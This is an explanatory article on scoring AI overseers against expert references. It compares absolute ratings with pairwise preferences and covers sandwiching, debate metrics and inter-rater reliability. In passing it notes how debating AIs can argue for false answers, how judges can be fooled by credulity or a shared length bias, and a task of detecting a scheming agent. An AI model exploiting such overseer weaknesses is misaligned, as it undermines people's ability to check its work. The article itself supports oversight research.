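# Absolute quality ratings and pairwise preferences as expert references for scoring AI overseers

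## What is an overseer scored against, and why does the kind of expert judgment matter?

An AI overseer is a person, an AI model, or a team of the two that judges an AI system's work. AI systems now write software, legal memos, slide decks and research proposals, and an overseer has to decide whether to accept the result, send it back, or train the system on it. The overseer often does not fully understand the work, as when a shop owner who cannot program has to approve a website. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task *scalable oversight*.

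Researchers usually test an overseer by comparing its judgments with those of experts in the field, called the *expert reference*. Experts can give their judgments in two forms. An *absolute rating* is a score for one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7 (many papers call this a Likert rating). A *pairwise preference* is a judgment of which of two outputs to the same task is better. The two forms record different parts of an expert's opinion, so which of two overseers scores higher can depend on the form researchers use.

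### The sandwiching design

The usual experiment for testing oversight is called *sandwiching*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it from a proposal made the year before. Researchers pick a task at which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert, so the model sits between the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using whatever form of help is under test, such as plain conversation, AI-written critiques or a debate between two models. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did.

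The experiment bans expert help because the non-experts stand in for people who will one day have nobody to ask when they supervise systems that no expert can check. The experts let the researchers catch mistakes that the non-experts could not have noticed.

Bowman and colleagues did not use experts in their own first experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which draws on specialised exams, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story. Every question had a known correct answer, so the answer key could replace the experts, which the researchers acknowledged was a relaxation of the design. Working alone, participants averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The model's best results were 66% and 67%. Participants who could chat with the model reached 75% and 77%,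 well below the published estimates for expert humans (90% and 93.5%).

Later research kept using answer keys, which make scoring easy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) lists five earlier experiments on debate, in which AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. All five measured how often the judge chose the right answer. Sudhir and colleagues think this is the wrong measure, and they give a good counterexample. Suppose the AI is free to choose which answer to argue for, and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school maths problems, so this judge would be right just as often without doing any overseeing.

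Their replacement measure compares a case where the AI argues for the true answer with one where it argues for the false answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first case, minus the logarithm of the probability that she gives the false answer in the second. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero would mean that the AI does as well by lying as by being honest. The measure still needs questions with known answers, but the objection also applies to every kind of expert reference, because an overseer's agreement with experts depends on which outputs the overseer sees. A credulous overseer looks better than it is on a batch with few bad outputs.

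*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related difficulty in two studies with human judges, again on question answering. It reports no known public test in which an oversight method, used with human judges and a modern frontier model, did better than letting the model argue for the answer it had chosen. If models are usually right about such questions, an overseer may have little room to help.

### When there is no answer key

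Most of the work that people want overseers for has no recorded correct answer. A research plan or a website design can be better or worse in several respects at once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls tasks that need this kind of judgement "fuzzy". One of its examples is deciding how much a given experiment tells us about whether an AI agent is secretly scheming. Splitting a fuzzy task into smaller ones helps only partly, because some of the pieces will be fuzzy too, and existing oversight methods assume that a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Anyone who scores an overseer against experts makes much the same assumption about the experts, even though experts disagree with one another.

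Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used a version of the absolute rating. A non-expert who wants a website starts with a single vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. An AI system then leads the user through a series of easy questions, mostly choosing or ranking options, and writes a product requirements document, which describes everything the website should do. The expert takes no part in the writing and judges the finished document against what the user wanted. Zhou and colleagues stopped at the document because a codebase takes far more skill to review, and because bugs in the code would make it harder to tell whether the system had understood the user.

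The user's intent is split into a list of small requirements, such as "responsive design", and a document's score is the share of them that it satisfies. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, free-form conversation scored 0.503 and the structured questions scored 0.670. A score of 0.67 means that a document satisfies about two thirds of the user's requirements, regardless of how good any other document is.

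The study shows where to use experts in such an experiment, but it gives much less evidence of what they would conclude. An AI model did the large-scale scoring, and another played the user in the main test of 37 cases. Human annotators checked the lists of requirements and found only 0.5% of the items unreasonable. Human judges scored only finished websites, and one human non-expert worked through 10 cases.

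*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from the real work of 44 occupations, is a prominent example of the pairwise approach. Professionals in the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as or better than a human professional's in 47.6% of cases. This figure measures the model's work only relative to the human's, so it would be the same if both were unusable or both were superb.

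GDPval also contains an overseer in the sense used here, an automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other (71%).

### Two scores from the same judgments

An overseer does not have to work in the same format as the experts. If it rates every output, those ratings also put any two outputs in order, so researchers can score the same judgments against either expert ratings or expert pairwise preferences. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the two traditional tests for AI judges. Pairwise benchmarks test whether the judge scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one, while single-rating benchmarks measure how closely the judge's scores correlate with the reference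 ratings.

The basic pairwise score is *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs that the overseer puts in the same order as the expert reference. With n outputs to the same task there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs make six. A *tie* is a judgment that neither output is better, or two equal ratings, and studies handle ties differently. *Ties Matter* (2023) allows three verdicts on each pair (the first is better, the second is better, or they tie) and counts the overseer as correct only when its verdict matches the reference's. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), the AI judge had to pick one document from each pair and could not declare a tie.

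The simplest way to score an overseer against absolute ratings is to average the size of the difference between its rating and the experts' rating for each output, ignoring whether the overseer's rating was higher or lower.

Suppose experts rate four outputs on a 7-point scale, and two overseers, X and Y, rate the same four. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Experts | Overseer X | Overseer Y |
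| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 6 |

X scores much higher than Y against the pairwise reference. X's ratings rise from A to D, as the experts' ratings do, so X orders all six pairs correctly, for a pair accuracy of 100%. Y wrongly rates A above B and C above D but orders the other four pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 67%.

Measured by average error against the absolute reference, however, Y does better than X. X is off by 3, 3, 0.5 and 0 points, an average of 1.625, while Y is off by exactly 1 point every time.

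The result depends on the scoring measure as well as the expert reference. Suppose the researchers had collected absolute ratings but scored the overseers by correlation, as single-rating benchmarks traditionally do. X would again come first, with a Pearson correlation with the experts of about 0.94, compared with about 0.88 for Y. Correlation ignores a constant shift and a uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale, which account for most of X's error. Asking experts for absolute ratings therefore doesn't guarantee that the level of those ratings affects the result.

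### What each overseer would get wrong

If X and Y had to decide which outputs were good enough to release, with a pass mark of 5, X would pass all four, including the two that the experts rated 2 and 3. Y would pass only C and D, as the experts would.

Some evaluations score this kind of decision directly. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares an AI judge's labels with labels that experts have settled on, and requires an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines precision (here, the share of outputs the overseer passes that the experts would also pass) with recall (the share of outputs the experts pass that the overseer also passes). Y has an F1 of 1. X has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so it falls just below the threshold even though it put every pair in the right order.

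*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* is about real overseers like X, AI models that overrate how relevant a passage is to a search query, with human labels from 0 to 3 as the reference. Two of its measures also apply to our invented example. The *overrate ratio* is the share of items that the judge scores above the human label, and the *mean bias* is the average signed difference between the judge's score and the human label. X overrates three of the four outputs and never underrates one, and its mean bias is +1.625. Y's mean bias is zero because its errors cancel out.

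An overseer can also agree with an expert on the order of items but not on the size of the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an AI judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained raw code recovered from a compiled program and a version that an AI model had tidied up. The judge and the human ranked the samples similarly (a rank correlation of 0.77), and both preferred the tidied version in nearly every pair. But the judge's gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times the human's, and almost all of the disagreement was in the scores for the raw code. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to tell which of the two was wrong, but a comparison of rankings alone would have missed the disagreement.

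Y's errors matter when an overseer has to pick the best of the four outputs. X picks D, the experts' favourite, while Y picks C, which the experts rated one point lower. Y never mistakes a bad output for a good one, and the experts placed the outputs in both of its wrong pairs only one point apart. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the usual assessments of AI judges give such errors too much weight. Pairs close in quality dominate the agreement figures, but mistakes on them barely reduce the accuracy of the overall ranking. The ranking depends mainly on pairs far apart in quality, which have little effect on the agreement figures. Their simulation and two collections of human-rated texts supported this. By their argument, Y is a better overseer than its 67% agreement suggests.

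That defence applies to outputs that are close in *quality*, not to outputs that merely look alike. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw, and frontier models missed many of the flawed ones. Two such proposals may share nearly every sentence, but only one would give valid evidence for its claim, so an overseer that confuses them has made a serious error. *Tampered ML* also notes that real oversight seldom offers a matched second version for comparison, so its accuracy figures probably overstate how well an overseer would do with only one proposal.

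How much each fault matters depends on the job. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise ranking with collecting preferences for training AI models, and single scores with tasks such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students, where the level of the score matters. X would therefore work well for collecting preferences but poorly for grading.

X's fault is also easier to repair, at least in principle. Because X ranks the outputs perfectly, a conversion table could turn its ratings into the experts' ratings exactly: 5 becomes 2, 6 becomes 3, 6.5 becomes 6, and 7 stays 7. A table for Y would have to reverse part of its scale, because Y gives the worse output of each close pair the higher number. But the half point between 6 and 6.5 on X's scale covers three points on the experts' scale, so a little noise in X's ratings would undo the repair. Drawing up the table also requires absolute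 ratings from experts. With only pairwise preferences, X would look perfect and nobody would think to correct it.

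## Are experts more consistent when they compare than when they rate?

Direct tests only partly support the claim that experts agree with one another more when they compare outputs than when they rate them. This claim is the usual reason for collecting pairwise preferences, which don't show how high or low an overseer's ratings are. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing AI applications, states that comparing often produces higher inter-rater agreement than scoring because it is mentally easier. In the direct tests, the advantage in agreement was large in one case, small in others, and more or less absent when the same people used both formats on the same material. Some of the advantage also seems to come from seeing two outputs side by side, which raters can do while still giving each output its own score.

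### Why comparing should help

Comparative judgment shows people two items side by side and asks which better meets a given criterion, on the assumption that they judge more reliably this way than when they evaluate each item alone. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to work by Thurstone in 1927.

Comparing removes one source of disagreement, which is that some experts rate more generously than others. We can write an expert's rating as q + s + e, where q is the output's quality, s is the expert's generosity, and e is a random error. If one expert rates two outputs, s cancels out of the difference between the ratings, leaving (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂). For example, if a strict expert would rate two memos 3 and 4 and a generous expert would rate them 5 and 6, they disagree about both ratings but agree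 that the second memo is better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging aesthetic quality agreed modestly more when they compared pairs than when they rated items on a 5-point scale. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons, versus 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators still differed in how often they declared ties when comparing, from never to as many as a quarter of pairs.

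A comparison also removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores, but not differences in their priorities. If one lawyer values thoroughness and another values brevity, they will disagree about the same two memos whether they rate them or compare them.

Ratings can offer much of the same benefit if the same expert rates both outputs, because a researcher can note which rating is higher and the expert's generosity no longer matters. A fair test of the two formats should therefore convert each expert's ratings into a ranking before measuring agreement. If comparisons still produce more agreement, then looking at two outputs together must make the judgment itself less noisy.

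Education researchers have argued about this for years. In *comparative judgement*, a method they use, judges directly compare exam scripts and quickly rank them by overall quality (Leech and Chambers, 2022, *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*). *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* reports that supporters of the method cite work from 1984 to argue that humans are better at relative than absolute judgments.

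Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, concluded that the number of judgments could explain any advantage of comparison. Many judges see each essay in a comparative exercise, whereas only one or two may see it in ordinary marking. They studied English essays from the GCSE, a school exam, that examiners had both compared and marked several times, and checked how well each set of scores predicted the students' results on other assessments. Marks predicted those results better when several examiners marked each essay, and better still after statistical scaling.

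Judges may not compare scripts in the direct way the theory assumes. According to the *Editorial* (2022) of the journal *Research Matters*, some judges find that they can only compare scripts by marking each one first, even when told not to, so their comparisons record only which script they marked higher.

### OpenAI's early experiments

Two OpenAI papers did much to establish comparisons as the way to collect human feedback on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first used ratings from 1 to 10, then abandoned them. Their reasons had as much to do with running the project as with accuracy. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before judging the labelers' work. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple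 strategy. Scores also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the changing quality of the model's outputs.

They switched to asking labelers for the best of four outputs. To check the data, they took 100 queries that five labelers had each answered, and two of the authors answered them too. On a task of continuing a text in a happy tone, an author and a labeler chose the same output 44% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts they did so 38% of the time. The authors agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time. (The main text gives the author–labeler figures as 38% and 46%, but the appendix lists those numbers as agreement between labelers.)

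These figures can't be compared directly with the better ones in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on Reddit summaries. Labelers there agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. But they were choosing between two summaries, so they would have agreed half the time by guessing, compared with a quarter of the time for a choice among four. The usual correction is to subtract chance agreement from observed agreement and divide by the largest possible gain over chance, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

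| Reddit summaries | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author and labeler, best of four (2019) | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Two authors, best of four (2019) | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Researcher and labeler, better of two (2020) | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, better of two (2020) | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with one another about as well in 2019 as in 2020. The main difference between the two years was in the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues had trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest. The 77% agreement rate is partly a result of that selection, and it is slightly inflated because the researchers left out every comparison where either person was indifferent. The labelers' apparent lead over the researchers could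 easily be chance, since the margins of error are 2 and 4 points.

Neither paper reports a test of whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Ziegler and colleagues mention early experiments in which people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions with absolute numbers, and tests on synthetic tasks in which comparisons were "almost as useful". Stiennon and colleagues justify their choice of comparisons in a footnote citing earlier work.

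To measure how good the summaries were, labelers nevertheless rated them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The best model's summaries received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries in the dataset. The preference results had already shown that people liked the model's summaries more than the human ones, but they could not have shown that more than half of the model's summaries scored below 7.

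### Direct tests

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings with *best-worst scaling*, where a rater sees several outputs and picks only the best and the worst. With four outputs, these two picks settle five of the six pairs and leave open only the order of the middle two. Crowd workers judged how faithful summaries by four models were to the original news articles, 100 from each of two collections. Three workers judged each set of summaries.

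The table gives two measures from the study. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much workers agreed on individual summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. To check whether the ranking of the four models was stable, Tang and colleagues used split-half reliability, which divides the workers' judgments into two groups and correlates the results.

| | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
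| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling won easily. Most of those summaries were accurate, so workers gave them 4s and 5s, and the small differences between such scores were mostly noise. Best-worst scaling forced the workers to look for a difference. The XSum summaries varied much more in accuracy, and there the two formats were about equally reliable. Simply lengthening the rating scale to ten points put ratings ahead on both XSum measures. (A version of best-worst scaling that also asked how far apart the best and worst summaries were did better still on individual summaries, with an alpha of about 0.3 on both collections.)

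Crowd workers are poor substitutes for experts, so the study by Song and colleagues matters more here. Professional translators judged Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations. In the standard method, a translator sees one translation and marks each error with its type and severity. The marks add up to a score, which makes this a detailed kind of absolute rating. Song and colleagues compared it with two side-by-side methods. In one, translators marked errors as usual but saw two translations at once. In the other, they only said which translation was better and by how much. The same three translators judged any given translation under all three methods.

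To make the results comparable, the researchers converted every judgment into a preference for the first translation, a preference for the second, or a tie. This is the fair test described above, because it removes the effect of each translator's severity under every method. The values of Krippendorff's alpha were as follows.

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors marked, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
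| Errors marked, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Better translation chosen, two side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Plain preferences were barely more consistent than separate scores, and for German the difference was 0.005. The largest gain came when translators saw both versions *and* scored each one. Song and colleagues found a likely reason in how translators marked errors that both versions shared. In Chinese-to-English translation, translators marked these errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one version at a time and 67% of the time when they saw the two side by side. A translator who marks a shared error in only one version introduces a false difference in quality between the two.

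These numbers are less reliable than they look. The translators gave the separate scores in 2023 and the side-by-side scores in 2024, when they had more experience. Song and colleagues write that the side-by-side methods did not significantly increase agreement among experts. They also deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, which keeps agreement low under any method.

The plain preferences do have a clear advantage in speed. They took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors, so a translator could cover about two and a half times as many translations in the same number of hours. (The number of judgments would rise by only about a quarter, because each comparison covers two translations.) If translators used the saved time to judge each translation more often, comparison could be more reliable overall for the reason Benton and Gallacher give, even though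 a single comparison is barely more reliable than a single score.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran the cleanest test of the two formats. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 dialogues, each with two possible AI responses. Each person rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. Two people judged each item.

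Before correcting for chance, raters agreed more often when they compared responses than when they scored them. Two raters gave a response exactly the same score 36% of the time, and made the same choice within a pair (first, second or no preference) 59% of the time. But chance agreement is more likely with three choices than with five scores. Given how often raters used each choice, they would have made the same choice within a pair about 36% of the time by chance. On a 7-point scale, chance agreement can be as low as one in seven.

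Weighted kappa corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. By that measure, ratings were slightly more consistent (0.48) than comparisons that included how much better the preferred response was (0.43). Reducing both formats to a simple ordering of the responses gave nearly equal results, at 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. The two raters favoured opposite responses in 14% of pairs with ratings and 19% with comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference data is of higher quality.

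The raters were students, and their instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so this result may not hold for specialists with clear criteria. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that raters mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Each format may create its own difficulties, but with only two raters per item, much of this difference could be due to chance.

Two other papers favor comparison. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also turned each rater's scores into an order and found higher agreement when people compared captions directly, even though it left out equal scores, which should have helped the ratings. *SAM Audio* (2025), on AI systems that separate sounds in a recording, had people score two outputs side by side and then say which they preferred. Judging outputs side by side rather than one at a time narrowed the margin of error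 on differences between systems by up to about 20%. An output also got a lower score when a better one was next to it.

That side effect matters for anyone who wants an absolute reference, because a score that depends on what else the expert saw is not quite absolute. Song and colleagues did not see this problem, as one system scored nearly the same in two different pairings. But its two partners were about equally good, so the check was easy to pass.

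### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The choice of outputs can affect agreement more than the format does. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. Agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

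Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two pairs of summaries from the same dataset, each judged by 22 people. The vote was 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on the other. In the evenly split pair, both summaries asked, in slightly different words, whether someone on a road trip should revisit places from childhood or see new ones. A study could report almost any level of agreement by choosing more pairs of one kind or the other.

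Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) show in *Compare without Despair* how to predict which cases will be hard. Because an AI model's answers to the same request vary, they sampled five outputs from each of two models and measured how similar the texts were. Their *separability* score is the similarity among the more consistent model's outputs minus the average similarity between the two models' outputs. It is high when at least one model writes in a recognisable way that the other does not share.

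They then showed crowd workers five pairs of summaries for each text, always from the same two models. On 100 news articles, workers picked the same model only 46% of the time. When separability was below about 0.2, most workers changed which model they preferred at least once over the five pairs, but at around 0.4, fewer than half did. So a single comparison can be a poor guide to which *system* is better, even if the worker is quite sure which *output* is better.

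However, the similarity of two texts is an imperfect guide to whether experts will agree on which is better. Song and colleagues found no clear link between how similar two translations were and how well translators agreed about them. And an expert who spots the planted flaw in one of *Tampered ML*'s near-identical proposals can easily choose between them.

Keeping only the pairs that experts agree on is not the best choice for training or testing. Gooding and Mansoor used four sets of 2,000 comparisons to train models that predict human preferences. A set with a natural range of agreement gave better results than the set with the highest agreement, and the set with the lowest agreement gave the worst. The problem is more obvious when testing an overseer, because almost every overseer would score high on a reference made only of easy pairs.

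The interface raters use can also affect how much they agree. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.59. Agreement fell to 0.46 with a new interface that asked them to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. The annotators had used the old interface for six months, and agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity explains part of the drop. Still, the drop is larger than most of the differences between ratings and comparisons in the direct tests.

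### What unreliable experts do to an overseer's score

When experts make mistakes, an overseer loses points for being right. It is possible to estimate how many from the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose every expert picks the truly better output with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 73% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' researchers did, then

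p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84.

A perfect overseer agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it would score about 84%.

The same errors also shrink the gaps between overseers. An overseer that is right with probability t scores 0.84t + 0.16(1 − t), as long as its errors are independent of the experts'. One that scores 80% is then right about 94% of the time, and one that scores 70% is right about 79% of the time, so a ten-point gap in scores means a gap of nearly fifteen points in accuracy.

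The 84% figure is based on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard, which they are not. At the other extreme, experts might always be right on 46% of pairs and guess at random on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect overseer would score only 73%. If quality differences follow a bell curve, which seems more realistic, a perfect overseer would score about 80%.

Stiennon and colleagues' data offer a rough way to choose between these cases. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Majority voting removes independent mistakes but doesn't help on pairs where labelers are choosing at random. The rise should have been about 6 points if all pairs were equally hard, about 3 with a bell curve, and zero with the mixture of certainties and coin tosses. The actual 5-point rise suggests a ceiling between 80% and 84%,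 but it comes from a different subset of the data, so this is only a sanity check.

Absolute ratings have a ceiling of the same kind. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If experts' errors are independent and equally large, reliability equals the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same outputs. A perfect overseer, which reports the true quality, would correlate with one expert's ratings at the square root of the reliability. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, an overseer whose errors are independent of theirs can be expected to reach a correlation of at most about 0.71 with either expert.

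Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, experts' generosity has a variance of 0.5, and random error has a variance of 0.5. If a different expert rates each output, generosity adds noise, so the reliability is 1/2 and the ceiling is 0.71. If every expert rates many comparable outputs and the researchers first subtract each expert's average, random error is the only noise left, so the reliability rises to 2/3 and the ceiling to 0.82. Pairwise comparisons remove differences in generosity automatically because the same expert judges both outputs in a pair.

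The average error also has a lower limit. Tang and colleagues had 43 workers repeat their ratings a week later without warning, and the ratings moved by an average of 0.92 points on the 5-point scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, an overseer that knew each worker's settled opinion perfectly would still miss a single rating by about 0.65 points on average. An overseer with an average error of 0.7 on such a task could therefore improve very little.

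Researchers can raise all these ceilings by asking more experts about each output or pair. If three independent experts are each right 84% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. Averaging three ratings with a reliability of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.87. But *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference ratings of audio needed three or four raters per item to reach moderate reliability, and that good reliability would multiply the cost of annotation by nine.

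Adding experts does not remove a mistake they all share. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gave human annotators outputs of deliberately different quality, so the right order was known in advance. The annotators recovered that order faster and more accurately by comparing outputs than by scoring them against expert-written rubrics. But roughly 66% of the advantage that preferences had over chance was associated with length. The better outputs may have been longer, in which case a preference for longer outputs would have produced the right order.

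A shared preference for length would make experts agree on the wrong output when the longer one is worse. This agreement would look like reliability, so the calculations above would set the ceiling too high for an overseer that judges quality correctly. An overseer that shared the experts' preference could score higher than the correct one. If length misled every expert on one pair in ten, a perfect overseer would lose ten percentage points however many experts voted, while an overseer misled on the same pairs would gain them.

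## Do ratings and comparisons of the same outputs agree?

Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs often fail to match, mainly because the two outputs often get equal ratings. In two studies, the mismatch was about 60% and 46% of pairs, and in both, about two in five pairs had equal ratings. The higher-rated output lost the comparison much less often: in 14% of pairs when different crowd workers did the rating and the comparing, and in 4% when the same clinician did both and rated only harmlessness.

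### The 60% figure

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, respond to instructions like those people give chatbots. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, to judge 500 pairs of responses. Some workers rated each response by itself from 1 to 7. Others saw both responses and picked the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' judgments in each format and turned the ratings into preferences, counting equal ratings as ties.

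The table shows how the two sets of verdicts lined up, as shares of all pairs.

| | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Rated: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Rated: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The verdicts match only on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which adds up to 40.6%. The formats therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for humans and 59.4% for an AI annotator, but its tables have these the other way round.)

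Most disagreements involve a tie. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those, or 14.2% of all pairs.

The agreement is still poor. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would match on about 33% of pairs by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.11, rising to about 0.32 for pairs where both formats named a winner.

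High ratings explain some of the one-sided ties. Workers rated about 80% of the responses above 4 and gave many of them a 7. Two responses can both deserve a 7 even though one is slightly better. Rounding the averages may have added more ties. In another part of the paper, Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did so here too, responses averaging 5.67 and 6.33 would both count as 6.

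More surprisingly, in 17.5% of pairs the workers who compared the responses called them equal even though the ratings differed, by 1.29 points on average. The option to call them equal was labelled "Use Sparingly", and workers might have chosen it more often without that label.

### How much of this is ordinary disagreement?

Thirteen workers gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons, so the 60% figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* cites the study as one in which the same annotators did both, but Bansal and colleagues' appendix describes two separate groups.)

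Their data give an idea of how much workers ordinarily disagreed with each other. They compared a fourth worker's preferences with the majority preference of the other three, giving one point for a match and half a point when only one side said "equal". The fourth worker scored 62.7%. Under the same rule, the ratings in the table above score 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0), so they predicted the majority's preferences about as well as the fourth worker's preferences did.

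The format may still have made a difference. The ratings pooled three people's opinions, while the fourth worker gave only one, so the ratings should have done somewhat better if both groups were judging the same thing. The half points also raise everyone's score. A worker who guessed at random, but said "equal" as often as the majority did, would score about 55%.

A small amount of error is also enough to produce the reversals. By the same formula as for pairs of experts, two sets of verdicts would name the same winner 66% of the time, the rate in the table, if each picked the truly better response 78% of the time and their errors were independent. A majority of three workers reaches 78% if each of them is right about 70% of the time. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, two people using the *same* format contradicted each other at least as often as the 14.2% found across formats, so that rate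 is not unusual.

Bansal and colleagues also found disagreement between two sets of ratings, which is hard to explain by a simple split between ratings and comparisons. They collected a third set of judgments in which workers saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. After conversion into preferences, these ratings disagreed with the original ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. That may be true, but inconsistency among the workers would produce the same result. Separating the two explanations would require collecting judgments in the same format twice and measuring how often they disagree.

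In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The painting experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* were more consistent, each giving the same verdict on 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated pairs. However, they saw the repeats within the same phase of work, sometimes after only ten other pairs, and may have remembered some of their answers.

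In the comparable result from Bansal and colleagues, the response preferred in a comparison also received the higher rating about 40% of the time. One person's inconsistency over three days is too small to explain a figure that low. Differences between people and the many tied ratings must explain a good part of the remaining disagreement, and the difference in format between rating and comparing may explain some of it.

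The evidence that format itself changes the verdict is stronger for AI judges. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo give both kinds of judgment on about 42,000 pairs, so differences between people could not explain any disagreement. They ran it at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. Its ratings and comparisons still disagreed on 58% of pairs, and chance-corrected agreement works out to only about 0.06.

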